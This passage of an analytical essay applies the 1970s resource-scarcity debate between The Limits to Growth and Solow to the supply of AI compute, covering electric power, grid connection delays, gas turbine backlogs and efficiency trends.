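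Daly's point holds for cakes, but Stiglitz is right that most of what people pay for is not sold by weight. Even Robert Ayres, who wrote in the same exchange as an ecological economist, denied that a given amount of material can provide only a finite amount of service, since people can re-use, repair and recycle it. But Stiglitz's defence gives up a lot by looking only 60 years ahead. The 1974 models were built to find out whether consumption could last for ever, which requires output per unit of resource to rise without limit. Over 60 years it only has to rise severalfold, which is far easier to believe. Solow himself accepted that a nearby ceiling on output per unit of resource means catastrophe, so the remaining dispute is about how far away that ceiling is for each resource. Couix concludes that neither side proved its case, because nobody had established how much economic value a given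 amount of energy or matter can yield.

Couix also questions what "capital" stands for in these models. Solow's examples of substitution include switching from oil to coal, buying goods that need fewer materials, and using equipment that saves fuel. In the first two, something other than capital replaces the resource, and the third is hard to tell apart from technical progress. An estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and resources may therefore combine several processes with different limits.

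A backstop such as solar energy avoids much of this dispute, because the economy no longer needs to get endless output from a shrinking stock. Neumayer (2000), in *Scarce or Abundant?*, notes that the sunlight reaching the earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as the world uses. The limit is on the flow of energy people can capture, which depends on how much equipment they can afford to build. Neumayer thought it unclear whether the cost would ever be reasonable, but cheap solar panels have since largely removed that doubt for electricity. Metals are a harder case, because abundant energy helps only if people can use it to extract them from ever poorer ores.

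### Estimates of substitution and of the cost of scarcity

Solow told his audience that the few available estimates looked favourable. He was relying on work by Nordhaus and James Tobin that put the elasticity above one. Later research did not settle the matter. Neumayer lists ten studies of capital and energy published between 1974 and 1994. Five found that the two are substitutes and five that they are complements, with values from −3.8 to 2.26. (These are Allen elasticities, based on how the use of capital responds to the price of energy. Positive values indicate substitutes and negative values complements, but they do not convert directly into σ.)

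One explanation is that some studies compared countries and others followed one country over time. Countries where energy has long been expensive have had time to replace their machinery, whereas a country hit by a sudden price rise has to keep using the machinery it has. Several of the ten studies do not fit this pattern, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Insofar as it is correct, substitution that works over decades can fail over a few years. The elasticity may also fall as a resource becomes very scarce, and data from when the resource was plentiful cannot rule this out. Stiglitz acknowledged this objection in 1979.

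Tests of Hotelling's rule have been just as inconclusive, partly because scarcity rents cannot be observed directly and market prices are an unreliable proxy. Neumayer cites the passenger pigeon, an American bird that hunters wiped out "with hardly a ripple in its commercial price". In a comment published with Nordhaus's paper, Robert Stavins argued that overshoot and collapse are realistic for wild species of this kind. Because the pigeons had no owner, nobody had a reason to save some for later, as Hotelling's rule requires.

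Nordhaus tried to estimate what scarcity costs the whole economy. He compared two projections for 1980 to 2050, one in which resources become harder to obtain and one in which they remain available without limit at current prices. He called the difference in growth the drag:

| Source of drag | Reduction in yearly growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
| Land | 0.052 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
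| Other minerals | 0.029 |
| Global warming | 0.029 |
| Total | 0.309 |

With this drag, output per head grows 1.29 percent a year instead of 1.6 percent, and world output in 2050 is 19 percent lower than it would be without it. That loss is substantial but far from a collapse. Nordhaus called the figures "extremely tentative". The environmental ones may be too low, since Martin Weitzman, another commentator on the paper, suggested that the true drag from pollution could be two or three times what society spends on cleaning it up. The energy and mineral figures come from models in which costlier sources gradually replace cheap ones, so they estimate the cost of scarcity if substitution works and are not evidence that it will.

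Nordhaus had more direct evidence about the past. He attributed about a quarter of a percentage point of the 1.5-point slowdown in American productivity growth in the 1970s to depletion, in which he included the cost of controlling pollution. He also compared resource prices with wages from 1870 to 1989. Relative to wages, oil and coal became at least five times cheaper between 1880 and 1970, and the prices of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by 1.6 to 2.4 percent a year over the century. Most of these declines stopped around 1970. The price of standing timber rose relative to wages by 1.5 percent a year between 1910 and 1986. Because wages rise with productivity throughout the economy, a resource can become cheaper relative to wages without becoming more plentiful. The figures therefore show only that most of these resources became less scarce relative to labour.

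### The Simon-Ehrlich wager

The most famous test of these ideas was a bet between the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make them scarce. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay if it cost less. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

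Simon was lucky that the bet began just after the commodity boom of the 1970s. Nordhaus found that every resource he followed except zinc and phosphorus became cheaper relative to wages from 1980 to 1989, but he warned against giving the decade much weight because the business cycle had probably influenced it heavily. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later recalculated the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Ten years is too short to separate a trend from a boom or a slump, and under Hotelling's rule a metal's price can fall for much longer while its scarcity rent rises.

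## What each argument predicts for compute

Both arguments are about an input that becomes scarce, and compute has several inputs. Training compute is the number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) × time.

A second identity gives the electric power that the chips need:

power draw = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

Overhead accounts for the electricity that servers, networking and cooling need on top of the chips.

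Since the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors do too. For the largest training runs since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and speed per chip 1.41-fold. Utilisation rose only about 1.1-fold, judging by the 22 models with data. Total training compute grew about 4.2-fold. (The four factors multiply to 4.0, because different models lack different data.)

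A developer who runs short of one factor can make up for it with another. Time is probably the factor closest to its limit. Training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Longer runs are unlikely to be worthwhile, since a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Once training time stops growing, the yearly growth in compute for frontier training runs will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. Adding chips would require more power capacity, which extending a run does not.

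Epoch AI used the second identity to estimate how much power all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need. Multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold and by an overhead factor of 2.5 gave about 30 gigawatts (GW), close to the peak demand of New York State. This is a maximum, because the chips never all run at full load together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates to a leading system in 2030 with 2 million chips and a power draw of 9 GW, or 4,500 watts per chip. With the same overhead, the projection implicitly assumes that each chip itself draws 1,800 watts, compared with 700 for an H100.

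The annual growth factor for power demand is the growth factor for computing power divided by the growth factor for energy efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware does about 40 percent more computing per unit of energy each year. If the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the power they need grows 2.5/1.4, or about 1.8-fold. This calculation covers only demand. So does Epoch AI's forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, which does not model whether anyone can supply that much.

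### Fixed proportions now, new proportions later

A finished data centre needs its inputs in fixed proportions. With the same overhead, 100,000 H100s need 175 megawatts. If the utility can deliver only 140, then 20,000 chips sit idle, and buying more chips adds no compute. Operators can instead run all the chips at slightly lower power, which slows them proportionally less than it cuts their electricity use, but this helps only a little.

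*Position* (2026), a paper on the energy use of AI inference, puts this into a formula. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and

tokens per second = min(K/c, P/e) × U

where K is the computing speed available, c the operations needed per token, P the power that reaches the computers, e the energy needed per token, and U the share of this capacity that customers' requests actually fill. Output depends on whichever ratio is smaller, so the elasticity of substitution between compute and power is zero. To find the scarce input, compare P/K, the energy available per operation, with e/c, the energy needed per operation. If P/K is smaller, power is scarce; if it is larger, compute is. But the answer depends on how one measures K. The same H100s can appear short of power if K is their peak speed, and short of compute if K is the speed they reach in practice. A company's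 statement that it lacks power and not chips is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

Chips also require logic wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in fixed proportions, so a manufacturer that runs out of memory can't use extra wafers to make more chips. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers use these inputs weeks or months before they sell the finished chip.

*Position* offers its formula as a short-run approximation, and the next design can change every number in it. Software can change within months. In measurements that *Position* collected for models with about 65 billion parameters, an H100 used about 3.5 joules per token when each of the model's numbers was stored in 16 bits, and about 1.2 joules with 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces the need for both power and chips, so it does not substitute one for the other. New chips can also change the proportions in the formula.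 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents.

Some savings can happen only once. The average data centre draws 1.56 watts for each watt that reaches its computers, and the best draw about 1.08. An average operator who caught up with the best could run 44 percent more equipment on the same grid connection, but the ratio can never fall below 1.

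Economists have found the same pattern in energy use. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) estimates that the American economy can hardly replace energy with capital and labour in the short run. After the 1970s oil shocks, however, energy-saving technology began to improve much faster, which amounted to significant long-run substitution. Casey (2019) gets a similar result from a "putty-clay" model, in which a firm can choose a machine's energy needs before building it but not afterwards.

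In one respect, the long run should arrive sooner for AI than it did for oil, because the fleet of AI chips is growing so fast that a better design can make up most of it soon after going on sale. Factories kept machines that used a lot of oil for a decade or more.

Supply adjusts more slowly. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the short-run supply of compute is "likely highly inelastic". In the model, the cost of rapid expansion rises with the fourth power of the pace for compute and with the square for ordinary capital, so doubling the pace multiplies that cost by 16 for compute and by 4 for ordinary capital. These exponents are assumptions, but *GATE* also cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises more than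 sixfold in two years. The elasticity of supply is therefore low within a year and higher over several years, but compute now grows as much in several years as the oil industry did in half a century.

### Stocks, flows and speed

The inputs run into different kinds of limits:

| Input | Kind of limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | Stock | Datasets stop growing unless developers reuse text or generate it |
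| Chips and memory | Flow: factory output per year | Installed compute keeps growing, by a smaller percentage each year |
| Electric power | Flow: new plants and grid connections per year | The number of chips that can run at once grows only as fast as power capacity and efficiency allow |
| Capital | Flow: what companies and investors will spend per year | Purchases level off, though each dollar may still buy more compute |
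| Time per training run | Ceiling of about nine months | Growth has to come from the other factors |

Text is an unusual stock because training does not use it up the way burning uses up oil. Every developer can train on the same page as often as they like. Text becomes a limit once one dataset contains all the useful text, because datasets can then grow only as fast as people write more, which is far slower than they have been growing.

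A limit on power is stricter than a limit on chip output. If power capacity stops expanding, new chips can run only by replacing older, less efficient ones, so installed compute grows no faster than efficiency.

For a flow, the time until demand reaches a ceiling is

t = ln(ceiling / present level) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth factor. A ceiling ten times higher buys 59 years at 4 percent growth, but only two and a half years when demand grows 2.5-fold a year. At the fivefold growth of frontier training runs, it buys 17 months. This favours *The Limits to Growth*, because an engineer who underestimates a ceiling by a factor of ten gets the date wrong by only a few years. Continuing efficiency gains help more than they seem to. With 40 percent more computing per watt each year, demand takes four years to reach a tenfold power ceiling instead of two and a half.

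Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, take this arithmetic to its extreme. They write the time to any limit as k/r, where r is the growth rate and k depends mostly on the logarithm of the limit's size. At 15 percent growth a year, energy demand would take about 60 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the earth. But they start from the world's total energy use and apply the growth rate they measured for data centres, which use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. If they had started from data centres' energy use alone, the answer would have been about 100 years.

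The power needed by AI chips is growing much faster than that. If it continued to grow 1.8-fold a year from 30 GW, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the earth in about 27 years. Under either argument, growth therefore has to slow within a generation, and it will probably slow much sooner because nobody can build power plants that fast.

Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation doesn't help date the slowdown. It includes a construction pipeline for new energy capacity, but supply keeps up with demand until about 2200. The growth rates are also fixed inputs, so higher electricity prices cannot slow demand. Nachtrieb and Smith mention that possibility only in their discussion of the results. Solow criticized World3 for the same omission.

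### Limits-to-growth diagrams of AI

Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, apply the pattern more broadly and identify six barriers to scaling: diminishing returns, a shortage of data, poor returns on investment, a shortage of energy, accountability for environmental damage, and organised resistance. They then draw causal loop diagrams, with arrows marked plus or minus to show whether one variable increases or decreases another. In the main diagram, six reinforcing loops drive growth. In one, larger models perform better, which attracts investment to pay for still larger models. Only one balancing loop, for diminishing returns, holds growth back.

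Three further diagrams describe how the industry responds to barriers. Efficiency gains save energy and water but encourage further scaling, a rebound effect. Synthetic data relieves the shortage of text but pollutes later training data. New power plants relieve the energy shortage but distract from "frugal AI", models that need less energy. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the industry risks "overshoot and collapse" and recommend that it ask how much AI is enough.

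An appendix gives a reason or an example for each arrow, but no strengths, delays or dates. Bhardwaj and colleagues say the strength of the rebound effect "needs to be established". Such diagrams normally leave out these details. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020), which recommends the diagrams for studying AI's social effects, describes them as "informal, high-level, and incomplete" and their arrows as hypotheses.

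The missing numbers matter because one diagram can produce very different futures. Take a single reinforcing loop and a single balancing loop, in which growth responds to how full the system was D years ago:

dx/dt = g·x(t)·[1 − x(t − D)/C]

Here x is installed compute, C is the level that its inputs can support, and g is the growth rate when inputs are plentiful. If g × D is below 0.37, x rises smoothly to C and stays there. Between 0.37 and 1.57, x overshoots C and then settles at it. Above 1.57, x keeps swinging above and below C indefinitely.

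Growth of 2.5-fold a year means g is 0.92. At that rate, compute approaches its limit smoothly if the delay is under five months, and cycles permanently around it if the delay is more than about 21 months. Chip factories take about that long to build, so overshoot is a serious possibility. In an economy growing 4 percent a year, even a nine-year delay would still allow a smooth approach. The equation exaggerates the danger, because companies can order ahead rather than simply react to outdated information, and because installed compute cannot fall much faster than owners retire chips. But it shows that whether AI overshoots depends on the growth rate and the length of the delay, which the diagrams leave out.

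None of the three outcomes is a lasting collapse, because C stays constant. In their appendix, Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish oscillation, which delays cause, from collapse, which requires growth to destroy the capacity it depends on, as overfishing does. Making chips does not reduce the world's ability to make more chips. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that AI might erode its own base if machine-generated text spoils the stock of training data or data centres damage ecosystems. Spoiled training data could limit AI, but they write that environmental damages "do not currently feed back into the growth loop".

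That harm could still be a good reason to slow down, and Solow also thought that markets fail when polluters do not pay. But the harm is a case for taxes or regulation, and does not imply that compute will reach a limit.

### Predictions that evidence can test

| What to observe | If *The Limits to Growth* is right | If Solow is right | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a shortage | Little useful warning | Rising prices, or advance orders from buyers who foresee it | No |
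| Prices during the first year or two | Sharp rise | Sharp rise | **Yes** |
| Prices after that | Stay high or keep rising | Fall back towards the cost of new supply or of a substitute | No |
| Order in which constraints bind | One after another | One after another | **Yes** |
| Effect of relieving a constraint | Each remedy buys less time, until several constraints bind at once | Buyers use the cheapest remedy first, and growth continues at a higher cost | No |
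| Response after a shortage | More capacity of the same kind, often too late | New designs, other sources and smaller models within a few years | No |
| Share of investment spent on the scarce input | Keeps climbing | Jumps, then levels off or falls | No, but only after a few years |
| Growth rate of compute | Slows late and abruptly | Slows early and gradually | Partly: both expect it to slow |
| Level of installed compute | Peaks, then falls | Keeps rising or levels off | No |

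The price rows are weaker evidence than Solow's original argument suggests. Under Hotelling's rule, prices rise early because a mine owner can hold ore back to sell later at a higher price, but factory owners can't store unused factory time. Chips and electricity may therefore stay cheap until demand reaches capacity. A late price rise would not refute Solow if buyers had foreseen the shortage and signed long contracts. High prices can also reflect a seller's market power.

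Investment shares are more informative over periods long enough for hardware to be redesigned. Suppose memory makes up 10 percent of the cost of a server and its price triples. With a fixed design, its share rises to 25 percent. If the next design needs half as much memory, the share drops to 14 percent, even at the higher price. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) describes the same pattern for fossil fuels, whose share of costs swings with the price but has been fairly stable over the long run. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds no noticeable rise in the share of income going to natural resources as a whole, which is less than 5 percent. That average could still hide a severe shortage of one component that only AI companies need.

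The response to a shortage should become visible sooner. Epoch AI expects a compute crunch to raise the price of frontier models, push everyday users towards smaller ones and encourage work on efficiency. All three would fit Solow's argument. If companies instead spend three or four years ordering the same designs at rising prices, the evidence would favour *The Limits to Growth*.

If installed compute falls, it might be because companies switched off chips they could not get power for, or because customers would not pay enough to cover the cost of running them. In the second case, the industry would have overshot demand, even if no physical input had run short.

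## Electric power and its substitutes

In November 2026, the AI site with the largest power supply is the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40 percent to these figures. Epoch AI estimates the figures from chip counts or from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

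A single training run has so far needed much less power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, put the largest runs of 2025 at 100 to 150 MW. GPT-4 had needed 22 MW two years earlier. If power per run has kept growing at its historical rate of 2.2-fold a year, the largest run of late 2026 draws roughly 450 MW, less than half of what New Carlisle can supply.

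The forecast calculates the growth in power per run by dividing the growth in training compute (4.2-fold a year) by the growth in energy efficiency and in training time. Training time matters because a longer run spreads its energy use over more days. EPRI assumes that efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year and that runs get 10 to 20 percent longer. Power per run then grows 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) in 2028 and more than 4 GW in 2030. Epoch AI concedes that this calculation could be wrong, because a limit on training time might slow the growth of compute instead of speeding up the growth of power.

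EPRI projected that the total for American AI data centres would rise from 5 GW in August 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030. The starting point was probably too low. Epoch AI's later count of chips came to 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, and the forecast assumes that half of the world total is American, which would be 15 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 100 GW for the end of the decade if the trend continues. By comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

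### The wait for a grid connection

A large data centre normally draws power from a high-voltage line through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Before connecting it, the utility studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load and builds whatever is missing. In the United States, connection requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025). Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less, so it can wait more than two years for a grid connection.

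Developers have responded by applying early and filing many requests. Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that large users in Texas were seeking connections for about 226 GW in late 2025, up from 63 GW a year before, and that data centres accounted for 73 percent of the requests. Those data centres would need about 165 GW in one state, more than either forecast gives for AI in the whole country in 2030. Many of the requests must therefore be speculative or duplicates, but the utility still has to sort through them.

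Substation equipment is scarce too. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, had about $26 billion of unfilled orders for grid equipment in September 2025. S&P Global (2026) reports a consensus forecast that this backlog will be $45.3 billion in 2026, which is more than three years of sales at the revenue analysts expect for that year. Part of the increase comes from the company's purchase of the transformer maker Prolec GE. A site that generates its own power still needs transformers and switchgear, so on-site generation does not avoid this shortage.

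### Gas turbines as a backstop

Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection generate power from gas on site. xAI, now SpaceXAI, brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way, according to Ostrovsky. Its Colossus site used mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power. Larger sites are harder to power this way because a gigawatt of gas generation needs a large pipeline. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI site with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, and most developers regarded such power as a stopgap until they could connect to the grid.

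The cost of turbines is a minor obstacle for AI developers. In October 2025 an analyst estimated the price of American turbine orders at $2,500 per kilowatt. Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, accepted the figure as a fair illustration but disputed that prices had peaked. The New Carlisle site had about 1.1 GW of capacity in mid-2026 and had cost about $35 billion. At $2,500 per kilowatt, turbines for the whole site would add $2.8 billion, or 8 percent, to its cost, and developers could pay twice as much for them and still go ahead.

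Gas therefore resembles Solow's backstop in its price but not in its supply, because only a few factories make large turbines. GE Vernova's order book, including reserved production slots, has more than doubled in a year:

| End of | Gigawatts on order or reserved | Years of output at 20 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 | 2.8 |
| September 2025 | 62 | 3.1 |
| December 2025 | 83 | 4.2 |
| March 2026 | 100 | 5.0 |
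| June 2026 | 116 | 5.8 |

The last column uses a generous figure, since 20 GW a year was GE Vernova's target for the third quarter of 2026. In the quarter to June, the company shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for 20 GW, according to Jaffe (2026), who also reports backlogs of 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi. These orders come from all over the world, and only some are for data centres. GE Vernova was by then taking reservations for delivery in 2031, as Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. A developer who orders large turbines today will wait about five years for them, compared with 55 months for a grid connection.

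For new buyers, then, the shortage has mostly moved, though buyers who reserved early or make do with small generators did gain time. Whether the relief lasts depends on the manufacturers. In October 2025, with a backlog of 62 GW, Strazik saw no justification for expanding beyond 20 GW a year. Solow had noticed the same hesitation in the 1970s among companies that could have made oil from coal. The hesitation is reasonable when a new factory would outlast the boom, but it delays the extra supply that high prices bring. Some of the backlog may also disappear, since a reservation is a weaker commitment than an order. Demand had eased a little by November, according to the headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

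The earlier delay equation roughly illustrates the effect of the longer wait. If power demand grows 1.8-fold a year, g is 0.59. With a four-month wait, g × D is 0.20, and demand approaches its limit smoothly. A five-year wait raises g × D to 2.9, far above the 1.57 at which the swings become permanent. Reserving turbines early reduces the risk of a shortage but increases the risk that they arrive in 2031 for customers who no longer need them.

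### Solar, batteries, reactors and orbit

Solar panels need neither turbines nor fuel, but they produce nothing at night. If a solar farm averages a quarter of its peak output, a steady load of 1 GW needs 4 GW of panels and enough storage to last the night. Current battery systems run down after a few hours, as Ostrovsky points out, so a site that relies on solar needs a second source.

The clean-energy journalist David Roberts argued on the podcast Supercool that solar, batteries and flexible demand are the fastest and cheapest new capacity, while new nuclear plants would come too late. His argument is more convincing for the grid as a whole, where other plants can cover the night, than for an isolated campus. Data centres already install batteries to get connected to the grid sooner, according to Latitude Media's *The great electron race*. Several projects in the western United States plan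 to start with gas turbines and later add solar, storage and small reactors, with the largest reaching 10 GW or more. Developers can plan such projects long before they have customers. The power developer Fermi, which is planning a huge gas-fired campus in Texas, lost 34 percent of its market value in one day when a prospective tenant pulled out of a $150 million deal.

Canary Media reports that the 2025 American budget law ended tax credits for wind and solar power but kept them for batteries, geothermal energy and nuclear power. Some clean-energy projects failed because grid operators asked for exorbitant connection fees or neighbours objected.

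Nuclear power comes closest to the long-run backstop that Solow had in mind. Axios describes Google and Microsoft as "willing to pay top dollar" for technologies that used to be too expensive, including advanced reactors. High prices should encourage substitutes in this way, but the process takes years. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, which the owner planned to restart in 2028. Even reopening an existing plant would take about four years, twice as long as building a data centre.

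Data centres in orbit would have sunlight almost all the time and need no grid connection. They have barely been tested so far. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25 percent efficiency. It would also need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiators at 60 °C, because in a vacuum the chips can lose heat only by radiation.

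### Idle capacity and training across several sites

Utilities build their grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of the equipment stands idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, found that American grids could supply another 76 GW if new data centres cut their use at peak times by a total of 0.25 percent of their annual consumption, or about 22 hours' worth. On paper, no other substitute requires a smaller sacrifice, since a developer would give up a quarter of a percent of its computing to get power years earlier. Ostrovsky objects that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy.

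The idle capacity is spread over many places, whereas a training run has usually needed all its chips in one place. Epoch AI worked out whether a 10 GW run could use 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its own share of each batch of text. The sites would then exchange their calculated corrections to the model and combine them before starting the next batch.

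A 100-day training run would have about 1.8 million such steps, each lasting 4.8 seconds. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel round a 4,800-kilometre fibre loop. Including the time to send the corrections for a model with 72 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds if each link had 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. Training would therefore take at most 5 percent longer. The network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centres.

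Practice is well behind this design. Google has trained models across neighbouring campuses, and Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can first, because long links add points of failure and each site needs its own permits. (Training over the ordinary internet is a separate idea. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds it growing 20-fold a year but unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.)

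The option of splitting a training run between sites has already changed at least one forecast. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a slowdown because no single site could get enough power. After a commenter argued that developers could split a run, the author lowered the probability from 33 to 15 percent. Developers who split a run are still limited by the power available across the country, which is much greater than at any one site but is shared with every other user of compute.

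### How much efficiency saves

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled about every 7 months, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electric power has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Converted into yearly growth factors, these are

compute: 2^(12/7) = 3.28

power: 2^(12/10) = 2.30

Dividing one by the other gives 1.43, so the largest sites get about 1.4 times more computing from each watt every year.

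The result is uncertain, partly because it divides one fitted trend by another. New Carlisle has the most electric power and Colossus 2 the most computing power, so the division compares different buildings with different chips. The compute trend is also based on only ten data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their margins of error, the growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, which would put the yearly gain per watt anywhere from zero to 2.2-fold. For most sites, Epoch AI also calculates computing power from electric power and the efficiency of the chips that the owner probably uses, so part of the gain comes from the assumed chip efficiency.

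Other data support a similar estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of leading systems doubled every 9 months and their power use every 13, so their performance per watt grew 1.33-fold a year. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improved by 40 percent a year, although Epoch AI found only 26 percent for a broader set. A yearly gain of 1.3- to 1.4-fold is therefore reasonable.

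At the trend rates, the record site of late 2028 would have almost 11 times the computing power of today's. It would need about 5.5 GW of electricity, or 11 GW if efficiency did not improve. But the largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is due to reach only 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If nobody builds anything larger by then, the record for electric power will have taken about 16 months to double instead of 10. If a site's electricity supply stopped growing, better efficiency would still double its computing power about every two years, as long as the owner kept replacing the chips.

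### Prices, pollution and local opposition

In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76 percent more than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. PJM, the region's grid operator, also runs a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The capacity price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $329 for the year starting in June 2026, the highest the rules allowed. Some observers blame PJM's demand forecasts more than a shortage, and point out that prices rose much less in Texas, where forecasts matter less.

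A new data centre raises household electricity rates if other customers have to pay for the lines it needs, but lowers them if it helps pay for existing lines. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often rose less than the national average. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* finds steep increases in California, Maine and Maryland but real declines in Iowa, Nebraska and Nevada, and lists storms, wildfires and gas prices among the causes.

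Solow would expect prices to rise, but data centres have little reason to respond to higher prices. Writing off New Carlisle's $35 billion over five years would cost its owners $7 billion a year. Running it continuously at 1.1 GW would cost about $0.6 billion a year, assuming a price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total cost by less than 8 percent. Most of the reduction in electricity use would come from households and factories, for which electricity is a larger share of spending. Substitution would still take place, but partly because other people went without electricity they would otherwise have used.

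The comparison with World3 is closest on pollution. In the model, doubling the resources removed one limit and led to a pollution crisis. In Memphis, xAI got around the limits of the local grid with gas turbines that reportedly had no pollution controls. University of Tennessee researchers then found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, had risen sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. The global effect is small so far, and the International Energy Agency attributed less than 1 percent of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 to all data centres. But the nonrenewable share of their energy has grown from about 60 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2026, compared with 57 percent for the American grid.

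Pollution around data centres could slow growth through politics long before it did the kind of damage that ends growth in World3. The civil rights organisation NAACP has held an event called "Stop Dirty Data", and some places have temporarily banned new data centres. Developers seem to be fighting back. *FP Week in Review 46*, from Faster, Please!, includes a Heatmap headline about lawsuits that call such bans unconstitutional. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote in 2025 that environmental damage did not feed back into AI's growth. The bans are such a feedback, though a weak one as long as developers can build elsewhere.

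### When could power run short?

Many people in the industry consider power the binding limit. In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI expected power to bind first. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Goldman Sachs that the American grid could hold back the industry. The article contrasted the United States with China, where the analyst Rui Ma heard people call electricity a "solved problem".

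Others think American supply can expand. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought, and Ostrovsky cautiously says supply can "probably" expand, because anyone who can afford the chips can afford the power. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* blames policies that governments designed when demand was flat. Results so far favour this side. Stargate's Abilene site grew from about 0.3 GW in April 2026 to 0.8 GW in November, and a record that doubles every 10 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that power is already a binding limit everywhere.

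A rough calculation suggests how long that can last. Suppose American AI needed 15 GW at the end of 2025 and its needs grow 1.8-fold a year. It would use up the 76 GW of idle capacity around the end of 2028. American generation grew by 3.0 percent in 2025, to a record 4,528 terawatt-hours, after 14 flat years up to 2021, as Richter (2026) reports in *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity. US Power Generation by Source in 2025*. That increase equals 15 GW of continuous output. If AI also got an increase that large every year, with nothing left for other users, the idle capacity would last only about ten months longer, and would still run out before turbines ordered today arrived.

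The weakest assumption is that demand keeps growing 1.8-fold, because someone has to make the chips and pay for them. At an industry forum in October 2026, research firms listed construction speed, immature technology and funding as obstacles alongside power and the grid. China has abundant electricity but not enough good chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

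## Chips, memory and communication between chips

AI compute needs chips as well as electricity, and chip production has its own bottlenecks. Making a chip takes several steps, most of which depend on three companies or fewer, and a shortage at any step holds up the others.

### From wafer to finished chip

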